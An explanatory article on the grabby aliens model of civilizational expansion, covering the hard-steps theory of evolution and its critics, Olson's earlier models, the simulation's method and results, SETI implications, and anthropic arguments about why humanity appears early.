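# The grabby aliens model of Hanson, Martin, McCarter and Paulson

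## What are hard steps, and where does the figure of six come from?

The grabby aliens model is a mathematical account of how civilizations might arise and spread across the universe. The economist Robin Hanson built it with Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson, and they published it in 2021. It is part of a long-running argument about why astronomers have found no trace of anyone living around other stars, even though the universe has an enormous number of them.

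*The Great Filter* (Hanson 1998) approached that puzzle by considering the chance that dead matter ever gives rise to life that expands through space and lasts there. Humanity seems to have some chance of doing so, but nearby space looks dead, so the chance for any given piece of dead matter must be astronomically low. Hanson called the whole set of obstacles between dead matter and lasting, expanding life the "great filter". He worried about how much of it still lies ahead of humanity.

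Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, concentrate on aliens that would be hard to miss. They call a civilization loud if it expands fast, lasts long and visibly changes the space it occupies, and quiet otherwise. Estimates of how many quiet civilizations exist are very uncertain because they are so hard to see. Loud ones would be easy to see, so the fact that we see none is usable data. They use the word "grabby" for the loud civilizations in their model, which by definition arise outside the territory of any other.

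Their central claim is that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, and that nothing like humanity can then arise independently in the space they hold. A civilization that sees an empty sky must have arisen before that deadline, which would explain why humanity seems to have appeared so early in cosmic history.

The model has three parameters. Two of them, how often grabby civilizations arise and how fast they expand, are estimated from when humanity appeared and from the fact that we see no alien civilizations in the sky. The third, a power n, sets how steeply the chance of advanced life rises with time, and is based on an older theory about evolution on Earth.

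### Carter's argument

The physicist Brandon Carter published that theory in 1983, starting from a coincidence. The Sun burns hydrogen for about 10 billion years (10 Gyr), and humans appeared nearly 5 Gyr after the Earth formed. Stellar physics and biological evolution have no obvious connection, so the two times could easily have differed by a factor of a thousand or a million.

*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) presents Carter's reasoning as a choice among three cases. If evolution typically needs far less time than a star lasts, humans should have appeared when Earth was much younger. If it typically needs about the same time, the similarity between the time humans took to evolve and the Sun's lifetime is a coincidence. If it typically needs far more time, almost no planet produces observers before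 its star dies, but on the rare planet that does, they most likely appear late in the star's life. Carter chose the third case, in which any observer should expect to find the two times similar.

To explain why evolution would take so long, Carter proposed that it must pass through a few hard steps. A hard step is a required transition whose expected waiting time is much longer than the time a planet stays habitable. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter (2007) compares a hard step to throwing two sixes in a row with a die, which is easy given hundreds of throws and hard given a dozen.

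A step with a constant chance of happening per unit of time has an average wait, a. If a is much longer than the available window T, the chance that the step happens within the window is about T/a. For example, a step with an average wait of 100 Gyr has about a 5% chance of happening in 5 Gyr. If it does happen in that time, it is about equally likely to happen at any moment in the window.

If two such steps must happen in order, the chance that both fall inside the window is about (T/a₁)(T/a₂). They come in the right order in half of those cases, so the chance of success is about T²/(2a₁a₂). For n steps it is about Tⁿ/(n! a₁a₂…aₙ). The difficulties of the steps affect only the constant multiplying Tⁿ, so with six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 2⁶ = 64 times the chance of producing advanced life.

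On the planets that succeed, the completion times of the n hard steps are like n points placed at random on a line of length T, taken in order. The points divide the line into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, the last of which is the time left after the final step. Easy steps still take their usual time. If they take a total of E, the average time for each hard step is (T − E)/(n + 1), as is the average time left at the end.

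On planets that complete every hard step in time, how long a step takes hardly depends on its difficulty. Suppose one step has an average wait of 100 Gyr and the next 10,000 Gyr, and a planet has 5 Gyr to complete both. Only about one planet in 80,000 succeeds. On those planets each step takes about 1.7 Gyr on average, even the harder one, because planets where it took much longer did not finish in time. One can therefore estimate the number of hard steps from the gaps in Earth's history without knowing how hard any of them was.

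Cancer researchers developed the same mathematics in 1953, thirty years before Carter. In their model, a cell turns cancerous once it has collected enough mutations, each with an expected wait far longer than a lifetime. Any single cell will almost certainly never turn cancerous, but a human body has about 30 trillion cells, and about 40% of people develop cancer. Hanson and colleagues report that human cancers typically need six or seven hard mutations, and sometimes as few as two. The similarity to the figure of six hard steps for Earth is a coincidence. Researchers have confirmed the power law in the timing of cancers, which is good evidence that the mathematics can describe a real biological process, but it is not evidence about whether Earth's history was such a process.

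Real histories will also contain other kinds of step. A delay step takes a fixed amount of time but isn't improbable, so it shortens T without changing the power. A try-once step succeeds or fails immediately, with no second attempt, so it multiplies the chance of success by a constant and doesn't change the power either. A single step can also add more than one to the power. If a species needs the right eye, hand and stomach all together, and the range of available designs for each grows steadily with time, that step adds three.

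### From gaps to a number

Hanson and colleagues treat two periods in Earth's habitable window as the most informative. The first is the roughly 1.1 Gyr left before Earth becomes uninhabitable for complex life. The second is the roughly 0.4 Gyr (range 0.2 to 0.8) between Earth becoming habitable and life first appearing. They take the whole window to be 5.4 Gyr. If e hard steps have happened on Earth, with no delays or easy steps, each period should last about 5.4/(e + 1) Gyr. The first period gives e = 3.9, and the second gives e = 12.5 (range 5.7 to 26). From these results they take a middle estimate of "at least 6".

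The two estimates differ by a factor of three, but individual gaps vary widely around their average. With n random points on a line of length T, the chance that a given gap is longer than x is (1 − x/T)ⁿ. For six steps, a first gap of 0.4 Gyr or less has a 37% chance and a last gap of 1.1 Gyr or more has a 25% chance, so neither observation is surprising. Three steps fit about as well (21% and 50%), and twelve are possible (60% and 6%). The two dates are therefore compatible with six steps and with many other numbers.

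Earlier estimates of the number of hard steps changed mostly because estimates of how long Earth will remain habitable changed. In Carter's model, the last of n steps occurs on average a fraction n/(n + 1) of the way through the habitable window. In 1983 he assumed a window of 10 Gyr, which put humans about halfway through and implied one or two hard steps. Climate modellers later concluded that the brightening Sun would make Earth too hot for life in about 1 Gyr, and Carter raised his range to between four and eight.

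His preferred list had six steps: the origin of life, photosynthesizing bacteria, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction, large animals and human civilization. The origin of life counts as hard only if life began on Mars and reached Earth on meteorites, because it seems to have appeared too fast on Earth alone. Without that step, he had five. He added that if 2 Gyr or more remained, a two-step history would be more likely.

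Watson (2008), in *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life*, put the number of hard steps below ten, with a best guess of four. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed two, three or four transitions and used the fossil dates to estimate how improbable each one was. With three (life, complex cells, intelligence), they found a probability of over 99% that the transition rates give a planet less than a 1% chance of completing them in time. That figure depends heavily on their starting assumption that average waits of up to 10 billion Gyr were possible, as they acknowledge. Because they assumed the number of transitions, their result is not evidence for six.

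### What the six in the model stands for

The n = 6 in the grabby aliens model is a volume power, the exponent for a region perhaps the size of a galaxy, with time measured from the Big Bang. The count of steps from Earth's history feeds into this figure, but it gives a planet power, with time measured from the moment one planet became habitable. Hanson and colleagues chose 6 as their "conservative middle estimate" of the volume power, not by listing six events. They gave 3 to 12 as the plausible range and also looked at values from 1 to 50.

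Earth's timetable may leave out some hard steps. Even the simplest known organisms are enormously complex, so some hard steps may have happened elsewhere before life reached the Earth, which would raise the power. Hard steps between humanity today and a grabby stage would raise it too. Hanson and his coauthors assume there are none, and that any future obstacles are try-once steps or short delays. Past delays would lower the power, because they use up part of the 5.4 Gyr, and a shorter window with the same 1.1 Gyr left at the end implies fewer hard steps.

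The power is usually higher for a galaxy than for a single planet. If stars form at a constant rate and their planets stay habitable for a long time, the number of habitable planets also grows with time, and adding up their chances turns tⁿ into tⁿ⁺¹. Actual star formation rises and then declines, so Hanson and colleagues fitted a power law to a more realistic calculation. The best-fit power was higher than the planet power except when planets have short habitable lifetimes. The fit was rough, typically within a factor of two for planet powers of 3 or more and maximum lifetimes above 50 Gyr, and worse if humanity is among the first civilizations to arise.

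The expansion of the universe matters because the simulations run in a rescaled time that removes the expansion. If the scale of the universe grows as time to the power m, a power of n in ordinary time becomes n/(1 − m) in the rescaled time. Hanson and his colleagues mostly use m = 2/3, which multiplies n by 3. Their best fit to the actual expansion gives m of about 0.9, which multiplies n by 10, so the simpler assumption understates the effective power by roughly a factor of three.

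Most of these corrections raise the estimated power. Six is conservative in the sense that a higher power makes humanity look even earlier, which would help the argument Hanson and his co-authors make. They also use six as the planet power when they calculate how early humanity is.

### Were there any hard steps?

Hanson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of no published criticism of the basic idea that some hard steps occurred, but there had been some. Carter had already replied to the suggestion that animals came late only because the air lacked oxygen, which taken by itself would cut the number of hard steps to zero. A group of Earth scientists and astronomers made that criticism at full length in a 2024 preprint, published in *Science Advances* in February 2025. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025)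 argued that there may have been no hard steps at all.

Mills and colleagues challenge the five most popular candidates for hard steps. All five seem to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking them improbable. They give several reasons a likely event might look unique. Other lineages may have made the same transition and died out without leaving a trace. The first lineage may have filled the niche and shut out later ones. Or it may have changed the planet so much that the transition could not happen again. Photosynthesis, for example, filled the air with oxygen and ended the conditions in which life began.

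Their best illustration is an amoeba called *Paulinella*. All plants and algae exist because a larger cell captured a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago, an event biologists long treated as unique. *Paulinella* did something very similar about 100 million years ago, and only three photosynthetic species of it are known. If those species had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists could not have recognized them as a second case.

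For the timing, the authors look to the environment.

| Candidate | Why it may only look unique | What it may have waited for |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | Life may have begun ten or more times, with one surviving line | Oceans, and an end to sterilizing impacts |
| Oxygen-producing photosynthesis | The first bacteria to manage it may have outcompeted the rest | Cooler seas, or more land and fresh water (disputed) |
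| Complex cells | Other mergers of simple cells may have gone extinct | Oxygen at 0.001–0.4% of today's level, in place by about 2.2 Gyr ago |
| Animals | At least four other lineages evolved complex multicellular bodies | Oxygen at perhaps 0.1–1% of today's level (date disputed) |
| *Homo sapiens* | Many species share parts of human intelligence; humans may have displaced close rivals | Oxygen at 53–59% of today's level, reliable only from about 0.4 Gyr ago |

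The case is strongest for humans, who could not have survived on Earth during the first 91% of its history. It is weaker for animals because, by some estimates, there was enough oxygen for them hundreds of millions of years before they appear in the fossil record. If those estimates are right, something else must explain the delay. Mills and colleagues say they have offered a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not refuted it.

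In the terms used above, they replace hard steps with delay steps. If only some of the steps are delays, Carter's model still applies to the remaining time. If all of them are delays, the planet power is zero. A planet then has no chance of advanced life until its last window opens, and a good chance soon afterwards.

In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, Watson (2025) keeps the hard steps but adds the time the planet needed to respond to each one: about 0.5 Gyr between the first oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the rise of oxygen in the air, and 1 Gyr or more between the first complex cells and the upheavals that preceded animals. When he excludes those 1.5 Gyr, his best fit falls from four hard steps to between two and three. He suggests that the steps were the origins of photosynthesis, complex cells and humans.

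The end date matters about as much. Mills and colleagues cite estimates that the biosphere, or at least its land plants, will last another 1.0 to 1.9 Gyr. Replacing 1.1 Gyr with 1.9 Gyr in the 2021 calculation, and lengthening the window to match, lowers the result from 3.9 steps to 2.3.

Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He grants that any one of the transitions might have been delayed until the environment allowed it. But he finds it hard to believe that the gaps between the great transitions just happen to be roughly equal to one another and to the time Earth has left, a pattern that hard steps predict.

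The even spacing of the candidate hard steps is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hanson and Watson both chose the steps partly for their spacing, which would tend to produce an evenly spaced list. The timing of the end of habitability is harder to dismiss. A late rise in oxygen explains why humans came late, but not why habitability should end after roughly one more gap of the same length.

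His other objection concerns the great filter. Eight of the nine steps in his 1998 version lie in Earth's past. If none of those was improbable, something else must explain the empty sky, and Hanson thinks it would have to be a try-once step still ahead of humanity, with an extremely low chance of being passed. Mills and colleagues offer two possible answers. Starting conditions such as a planet's mass and composition could be try-once steps, so planets like Earth may be rare. They also point out that most people who search for alien signals do not find the silence puzzling, given how little of the sky anyone has searched.

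Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of the oxygen argument. They set the chance of one transition to zero until oxygen approached modern levels, and the chance of intelligence to zero until vertebrates lived on land. Fast rates became much more probable, but over 60% of the probability remained on rates that give a planet less than one chance in a trillion. This shows only that late oxygen does not rule out hard steps, because the figure depends on the same generous starting assumption as before.

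Much of the disagreement is about whether the rise of oxygen was a matter of luck. Carter answered the objection in 2007 by saying that if it was, waiting for oxygen was waiting for a hard step. Mills and colleagues argue that once bacteria had evolved oxygen-producing photosynthesis, an oxygen-rich atmosphere was only a matter of time. Watson could accept that and still say that this kind of photosynthesis was unlikely to evolve, because it joins two separate light-capturing systems to a unique catalyst that splits water, and as far as anyone knows it evolved only once.

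In the grabby aliens model, Watson's two or three steps per planet could still support a volume power of six after allowing for star formation and the actual expansion of the universe. A planet power of zero would be too low, because only the slow growth in the number of old enough planets would then make later dates more likely.

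## How does the model work, and what does it predict?

Hanson and colleagues define a grabby civilization by four assumptions:

- It expands in every direction at a steady speed, the same for all grabby civilizations.
- It clearly changes the look of the space it controls.
- The chance that one arises in a given region grows as a power of time, except that none can arise inside another's territory.
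- It lasts until another grabby civilization displaces it.

Other civilizations might still arise inside grabby territory, but they would see that they were in it. Humans see no sign of this, so Hanson and his coauthors leave such civilizations out. They also reject the "zoo hypothesis", the idea that aliens already control our part of space and hide from us.

They argue that selection favors steady expansion. Species, cultures and organizations on Earth have tended to spread into empty territory whenever they could. Where new territory offers resources, the groups that colonize it multiply, so the habits that lead to colonizing become more common regardless of what any individual wants. Using resources on a large scale also tends to change how a place looks.

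To stop expanding, a civilization that spans many galaxies would have to coordinate over enormous distances. If some groups stay put, others can carry on past them, and an order to halt would take millions of years to reach the frontier. Diseases and innovations likewise tend to keep spreading through a large population even when they die out in some places. Hanson and colleagues regard these as tendencies, not laws of nature. But if even a few civilizations expand like this, those few end up occupying most of the universe.

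The argument is weaker for a civilization that has not yet started expanding, because it is still small enough to agree not to expand. A civilization that makes that choice counts as quiet, and the model allows any number of quiet civilizations.

### Olson's earlier models

The physicist S. Jay Olson had already worked out much of this. His paper *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) treats expanding civilizations like bubbles in boiling water, which form at random places and grow until they meet. He argued that starting such an expansion could take few resources, since it needs only one probe that can copy itself and follow detailed instructions.

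Olson (2015), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, used the date of humanity's arrival to estimate how often expanding civilizations arise. He ran 81 scenarios, with expansion speeds from 0.1 to 0.9 of lightspeed and three accounts of how the appearance rate changes over time. In each, he placed humanity at the average arrival date, or one or two standard deviations later. In every scenario with a speed of 0.9, he expected fewer than one visible civilization, no matter how far astronomers could look.

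Hanson's group did its first work without knowing of these papers. In his blog post *Hail S. Jay Olson*, Hanson credits Olson with the same basic assumptions and nearly the same way of estimating the appearance rate and the speed. He writes that his own group added the hard-steps power law and the finding that humanity looks very early once that law is included. Olson had instead based his appearance rate on when Earth-like planets formed, plus a few billion years for evolution.

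The change affects what we can infer from the date humanity appeared. If advanced life arises mainly around stars like the Sun, Olson's appearance rate rises, peaks and then declines, so humanity's date looks ordinary even if nobody ever expands. Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, therefore used the date only to set an upper limit on how common expanding civilizations can be before humanity would be implausibly late. At that limit, they would already hold about 63% of galaxies, but the true share could be far smaller.

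Under a power law, by contrast, the chance of advanced life keeps rising, and in the grabby aliens model only the spread of grabby civilizations stops new ones from arising. If grabby civilizations were extremely rare, most civilizations would arise long after today. Our date therefore sets both a lower and an upper limit on their number, which lets Hanson and colleagues estimate it. The estimate depends on the assumption that the chance of advanced life does keep rising.

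### How often grabby civilizations arise

The chance that a grabby civilization has arisen in a galaxy-sized region by time t is (t/k)ⁿ, as long as no other has taken the region first. Here t is the time since the Big Bang, n is the volume power and k is a timescale. A larger k makes grabby civilizations rarer. If n is 6, doubling k makes them 64 times rarer. With the same n, if one galaxy in a million had produced a grabby civilization by now, k would be about 138 Gyr, ten times the age of the universe.

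To estimate k, Hanson and colleagues assume that humanity has some chance of giving rise to a grabby civilization, and that if it does, it will be within about 10 million years. That is less than 0.1% of the age of the universe, so today's date approximates the date when the expansion would begin. They also assume that our place and time are not unusual among those where grabby civilizations begin. Today's date, 13.8 Gyr after the Big Bang, is then close to a random draw from all grabby origin dates.

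Humans may never expand. Hanson and his coauthors respond to this objection by comparing our situation to standing on a strange planet and judging, from the way things bounce around you, that you could jump 1.3 metres instead of the usual 0.5. You can infer that gravity is weak without jumping.

This reasoning works in their model because every quiet civilization has the same chance of becoming grabby, whatever its date. Civilizations that expand therefore have the same spread of dates as those that don't, so a date from either group is informative about both. If later civilizations were much more likely to expand than earlier ones, humanity's date would be a poor guide to when grabby civilizations appear. There is a separate dispute about whether it makes sense to treat our date as a random draw at all, which matters most for the argument from earliness.

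Hanson and his coauthors treat humanity as equally likely to hold any rank in the distribution of grabby origin dates, rather than assuming it falls in the middle. This gives a range of values for k. For powers of three or more, the middle half of that range fixes the rate at which grabby civilizations arise to within about a factor of two.

### How fast they expand

With these assumptions, grabby civilizations hold on average a third to a half of the universe when a new one arises. Astronomers see no such territory. Hanson and colleagues explain this by supposing that the frontiers move at nearly the speed of light, so the light that would reveal a civilization reaches an observer only shortly before the civilization does.

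Suppose a grabby civilization began a time T ago, with T adjusted to remove the effect of the universe's expansion. Its light has reached Earth if it began within a distance cT, where c is the speed of light. If it began within the shorter distance sT, where s is its expansion speed, its frontier would also have reached Earth, and humanity would not have arisen. We could therefore see only civilizations that began between these two distances. Volume grows as the cube of distance, so this outer shell contains a fraction 1 − (s/c)³ of the possible origins within cT.

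This factor appears in Olson's formulas. The figures below follow from those formulas, but are not in his paper or the one by Hanson and colleagues. The last column is for a civilization that arises when 40% of the universe is already taken.

| Expansion speed (fraction of lightspeed) | Share of origins whose light could have arrived but whose frontier would not have | Chance of seeing no aliens |
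|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 96% | 2 in a million |
| 1/2 | 87.5% | 3% |
| 3/4 | 58% | 50% |
| 9/10 | 27% | 83% |

Hanson and colleagues averaged over all grabby origins, including early ones that arise when the universe is much emptier. Low speeds fit the empty sky better in this average than in the table, but speeds below about a third of lightspeed still fit it very badly. They conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light.

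Telescopes are unlikely to have missed a small patch of alien territory. In *Why We Can't See Grabby Aliens*, Hanson explains that a territory looks small only if the light we see left it soon after its expansion began. Few alien civilizations began at the right time for this, so nearly all visible territories would look far larger than the full Moon.

Hanson and his coauthors chose a high expansion speed to fit the empty sky, so the empty sky is not evidence for their model. The sky would also look empty if there were no grabby civilizations. Separately, they expect high speeds because civilizations competing for territory would expand as fast as they could. Olson adds that the resources needed to go faster must become infinite somewhere below lightspeed, so all advanced civilizations should have roughly the same practical speed limit.

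A different rule for reasoning from our own existence weakens the case for high speed. In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, Olson and Ord (2021) applied the self-indication assumption, on which you should reason as if you were drawn at random from all possible observers. This makes slow expansion more likely, because it leaves more room for civilizations like ours. Olson and Ord therefore divide the initial probability of each speed by the cube of that speed. If 0.1 and 0.9 of lightspeed started out equally likely, 0.1 becomes 729 times as likely as 0.9.

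A survey that finds no aliens shifts the estimate back towards higher speeds. But in Olson and Ord's formulas, even a survey certain to detect every visible civilization would only cancel the earlier shift, so finding no aliens would give no overall reason to expect fast expansion. Hanson and colleagues reach a different answer because they first use the date humanity appeared to fix how common grabby civilizations are, while Olson and Ord leave this open over many orders of magnitude. In *replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Tristan Cook also found that the choice of rule changes whether one should expect grabby civilizations at all.

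### The simulation and its results

Hanson and colleagues simplify the geometry by using coordinates that remove the expansion of the universe. They measure distance on a grid that stretches with the universe, so that galaxies stay at nearly fixed points (co-moving space). They rescale time so that light always crosses the same grid distance in the same interval (conformal time). A civilization's frontier also moves at a constant speed in these coordinates, because the civilization can stop at each galaxy, build new ships and set off again at full speed. A thrown object would instead slow down relative to the galaxies it passes.

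Each run of the simulation has three stages:

1. Scatter 100 million possible origins at random through a box, and give each a random date that follows the power law. A volume power of six becomes 18 in conformal time.
2. Starting with the earliest, delete every origin that lies inside the territory of an earlier civilization.
3. Take one of the remaining civilizations, set its starting date to 13.8 Gyr, and stretch or shrink all the other dates to match. Repeat this for the others, giving each equal weight.

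Humans see no aliens, so for the last stage Hanson and his coauthors use only civilizations that see none at their origin. They average most results over five runs.

Hanson and his coauthors do not need to run a separate simulation for every expansion speed and timescale. Halving the speed halves the distances between civilizations but otherwise leaves the pattern unchanged, and changing the timescale k stretches or shrinks the whole pattern. Only the power n and the number of spatial dimensions change the pattern's shape.

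In their summary of the results, Hanson and his coauthors estimate that grabby civilizations now control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume. Each would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, if civilizations stop expanding where they meet. Our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Their press release, Grabby Aliens (2021), estimates about one grabby civilization per million galaxies.

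Most of these galaxies are small. The average one in their count has about 100 million stars, and the Milky Way has about a thousand times as many. Each civilization would hold as many stars as 100 to 30,000 Milky Ways. The meeting times also assume that humanity expands. If it didn't, the aliens would take twice as long to arrive, measured in conformal time.

The earliest civilizations get the largest territories, and late ones fill the gaps between them. A higher power bunches the starting dates together, which makes territories smaller and meetings sooner. The authors give detailed figures for a power of six and an expansion speed of half lightspeed:

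| For each grabby civilization | 1st percentile | 25th percentile | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date (Gyr after the Big Bang) | 8.99 | 15.25 | 21.24 |
| Wait until it meets another (Gyr) | 0.019 | 0.488 | 2.226 |
| Wait until it sees another (Gyr) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Widest alien territory in its sky (radians) | 0 | 0.132 | 0.908 |
| Share of the universe still empty when it starts | 1% | 32% | 83% |

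The percentiles apply to each row separately, so a column does not describe a single civilization. The middle half of the angles runs from about 8 to 52 degrees. For comparison, the Moon is half a degree across in the sky.

In this scenario, more than three quarters of grabby civilizations can see aliens from the start. Humanity can't, so it would have to belong to the minority, most of which appear early. This is why 13.8 Gyr falls in the earliest quarter of the starting dates. If the true speed is close to half lightspeed, grabby civilizations therefore probably hold less of the universe today than the headline estimate of 40 to 50%.

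### Quiet civilizations and the search for signals

SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, usually looks for quiet civilizations. The model does not fix how many of these there are. Hanson and colleagues use R for the number of quiet civilizations for each one that becomes grabby. A quiet civilization, such as humanity today, then has a 1/R chance of becoming grabby.

The rest of the model fixes the number of grabby civilizations, so a larger R means more quiet ones to find but a smaller chance that humanity will ever expand. For a power of six, the table gives the approximate value R must exceed for us to expect one other quiet civilization in each place. The lightspeed figures come from the paper, and the half-lightspeed ones follow from its scaling rules.

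| Where the quiet civilization is | R, if grabby civilizations expand at lightspeed | R, at half lightspeed |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, and active when the light now reaching Earth left it | 1,000 | 250 |
| In our galaxy, at any time up to now | 10,000 | 1,250 |
| In our galaxy, and active now | 10 million | 2.5 million |

The figures for active civilizations are based on each lasting a million years. If civilizations last a tenth as long, R must be ten times larger. Beacons that outlast their builders would be easier to find.

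In a Twitter poll by one of the authors, the median answer gave humanity a 40% chance of becoming grabby, which implies an R of about 2.5. If R were that low everywhere, we would expect only about 1/4,000 of another civilization ever to have arisen in our galaxy if grabby civilizations expand at lightspeed, or 1/500 if they expand at half lightspeed. Someone who expects SETI to find a civilization in the Milky Way must therefore think that very few civilizations ever expand.

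Hanson and colleagues call the transition chances that SETI would need "depressingly low". A low chance doesn't have to mean that civilizations die out, since some may choose not to expand, but Hanson and colleagues think that in many cases they would be unable to expand. SETI's failure so far is only weak evidence about R, because searches have covered a tiny fraction of the galaxy's stars. The self-indication assumption makes larger values of R more likely, in proportion to R, because they mean more civilizations like ours.

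### Simplifications, and territory that is hard to see

Hanson and colleagues say their model is plausibly oversimplified. Real expansion speeds might vary with local resources and obstacles, and parts of a civilization might stop or die out. The model spreads the origins of civilizations evenly through space, although galaxies cluster on scales below about 100 million light-years. It also ignores any delay between a civilization's arrival in a galaxy and visible changes there. Olson had found that even a 100-million-year delay would change the apparent speed of the frontier by less than 1% over nearly all of the relevant period.

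A more serious weakness is that the power law fits poorly if humanity is among the first grabby civilizations, because most of the others would then arise after the formation of suitable stars had begun to decline. Hanson and his coauthors warn that this makes their estimates of the longest waits and largest territories less reliable. The problem is worse if grabby civilizations expand at well below lightspeed, since an empty sky is then a sign that humanity is early among them.

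Hanson and his coauthors also assume that grabby territory would be obvious. One obvious sign would be a galaxy that turns much of its starlight into waste heat. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) notes that the G-HAT survey searched infrared data for such galaxies and found no clear case of a civilization dominating a galaxy. But civilizations might change their territory in ways nobody has yet learned to recognize, and machines might expand without leaving a visible trace.

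In *Are Expansive Aliens Obvious?*, Hanson considers the case where the changes are subtle, but humans would still have noticed if they were inside such a territory. The estimates of when grabby civilizations arise would still hold, but not seeing these civilizations in the sky would no longer rule out low speeds. Slower civilizations would also be closer together, with a thousand times as many in the same volume for each tenfold drop in speed.

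Astronomers might then find the borders. A territory that has not yet met another is a sphere, so its edge would appear as a circle in the sky, and galaxies inside the circle would differ slightly from those outside. Where territories have met, only arcs of the circles would remain. Hanson and colleagues predict many long arcs if expansion is slow, though a civilization that arises early would see fewer.

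## Did humanity appear early, and would expanding aliens explain it?

In the grabby aliens model, Hanson and colleagues assume that humanity appeared at a typical time for a civilization. To see whether that time would also be typical without grabby civilizations, they calculated when advanced life would arise if no civilization ever prevented another from appearing.

### The calculation

For each date t, they add up the contributions of stars born at every earlier date b. Each contribution is three quantities multiplied together:

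- **Hard steps:** (t − b)ⁿ⁻¹, where n is the planet power. The chance that a planet has finished its hard steps by a given age grows as that age to the n, so the rate of finishing at that age grows as the age to the n − 1.
- **Star formation:** the rate at which stars suitable for life formed at date b.
- **Habitability:** the share of those stars' planets that are still habitable at age t − b.

Stars formed fastest about 4 Gyr after the Big Bang, but supernovae and gamma-ray bursts would have sterilized many early planets. Hanson and colleagues therefore put the peak formation of suitable stars at 12 Gyr. Assuming an earlier peak makes humanity look only modestly less early.

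How long planets stay habitable matters much more. Small stars are more common than large ones and burn their fuel more slowly. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, and some last two thousand times as long. The number of stars with lifetimes up to L grows roughly as the square root of L. Nobody knows how long their planets can support the evolution of advanced life, so the calculation covers maximum habitable lifetimes from 5 to 20,000 Gyr.

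With n = 6, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million (10⁶) times the chance of producing advanced life. If some planets stay habitable for 100 Gyr, then by the square-root rule only about one civilization in three million would arise on a planet that lasts 10 Gyr or less. With n = 1, the share would be about one in 30.

The table gives humanity's rank among the arrival dates of all advanced life, in a universe without grabby civilizations.

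| Planet power | Maximum habitable lifetime | Humanity's rank |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 Gyr | Below 10.6% |
| 3 | 15 Gyr | Below 10% |
| 2 | 20 Gyr | Below 8.4%, or 12.4% if heavy stars are strongly favoured |
| 3 or more | 50 Gyr or more | Below 1% |

Over 99% of advanced life would arrive after today unless the power n is below 3 or the maximum habitable lifetime is below 50 Gyr. If that maximum exceeds 1,000 Gyr, humanity is in the earliest 1% for almost any n. With a maximum of 10 Gyr, though, humanity is only in about the earliest tenth, a mild coincidence. Humanity's early arrival is therefore a serious puzzle only if planets can stay habitable for several times the Sun's lifetime.

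The Sun's age is a second clue, and it favours a lower power. If planets can last more than about 20 Gyr and n is above about 4, fewer than 10% of the stars that had produced advanced life by now would have formed as late as the Sun. Hanson and colleagues infer that either the planet power is fairly low or some hard steps happened at an older star before life reached Earth.

### Are the planets of small stars habitable?

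Humanity would not look very early if planets of small, long-lived stars could not support advanced life. Such stars are dim, so a planet must orbit close to one to have liquid water. At that distance, it may keep one side permanently facing the star (tidal locking) and be exposed to harmful flares. Other possible problems are too little ultraviolet light early on, a runaway greenhouse effect, and the early loss of the atmosphere and plate tectonics.

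Hanson and colleagues reply that these handicaps would have to exclude small stars almost completely. Suppose the power law holds with n = 6, and only one in 10,000 of the planets that could last 100 Gyr is habitable. Then 10,000 such planets would still produce a hundred times as many civilizations as 10,000 habitable planets that last 10 Gyr.

They also argue that a strict limit assumes advanced life must follow a path like Earth's. Ocean worlds seem to make up a large fraction of planets, and most of the listed problems hardly affect them. Life might also be possible around binary stars or near brown dwarfs, objects too small to burn hydrogen as stars do. These possibilities are a good reason not to rule out advanced life on long-lived planets, but they are not evidence that it evolves there.

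A long habitable window may also be less of an advantage around a small star. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Tristan Cook's *replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* cited a formula by Hanson that raises habitable volume, metabolism per unit of volume, and available time to the nth power. By this formula, a planet with ten times as much time but a tenth of the metabolism has no advantage. Cook agreed that this would make humanity look less early.

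### The deadline

Hanson and colleagues instead rely on the deadline that grabby civilizations set. This deadline excludes most late arrivals from the calculation of how early humanity is, so humanity's date is ordinary among the rest. The deadline applies to any kind of life on any kind of planet, so the explanation does not require Earth's path to be the only one.

A future deadline cannot have caused humanity to appear when it did. It can only make that date less surprising, and other deadlines would do this equally well. Another possible deadline, which Cook considers, is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at lightspeed and destroy everything it reached. In one of his examples, if one civilization in a thousand triggered it, about half of space would eventually be consumed. So even if the argument from earliness works, we would need other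 reasons to think that grabby civilizations are the deadline.

### Early compared with whom?

Calling the time of humanity's appearance surprising implies that humanity could have appeared at another time, as if it had been drawn at random from a set of civilizations. Philosophers call this set a reference class and disagree about how to draw from it.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from the actual observers in your reference class. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), which came up in the estimates of expansion speed, you reason as if you were drawn from all possible observers, which favours worlds with more observers like you.

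The choice matters a great deal here. Imagine two possible worlds:

| | Without a deadline | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Civilizations that ever arise | 1,000 | 20 |
| Civilizations as early as humanity | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that a random civilization is this early | 1% | 50% |

Under SSA, our early date multiplies the odds of the world with a deadline over the other world by 50. Under SIA, our early date doesn't change the odds, because each world contains ten civilizations in our position.

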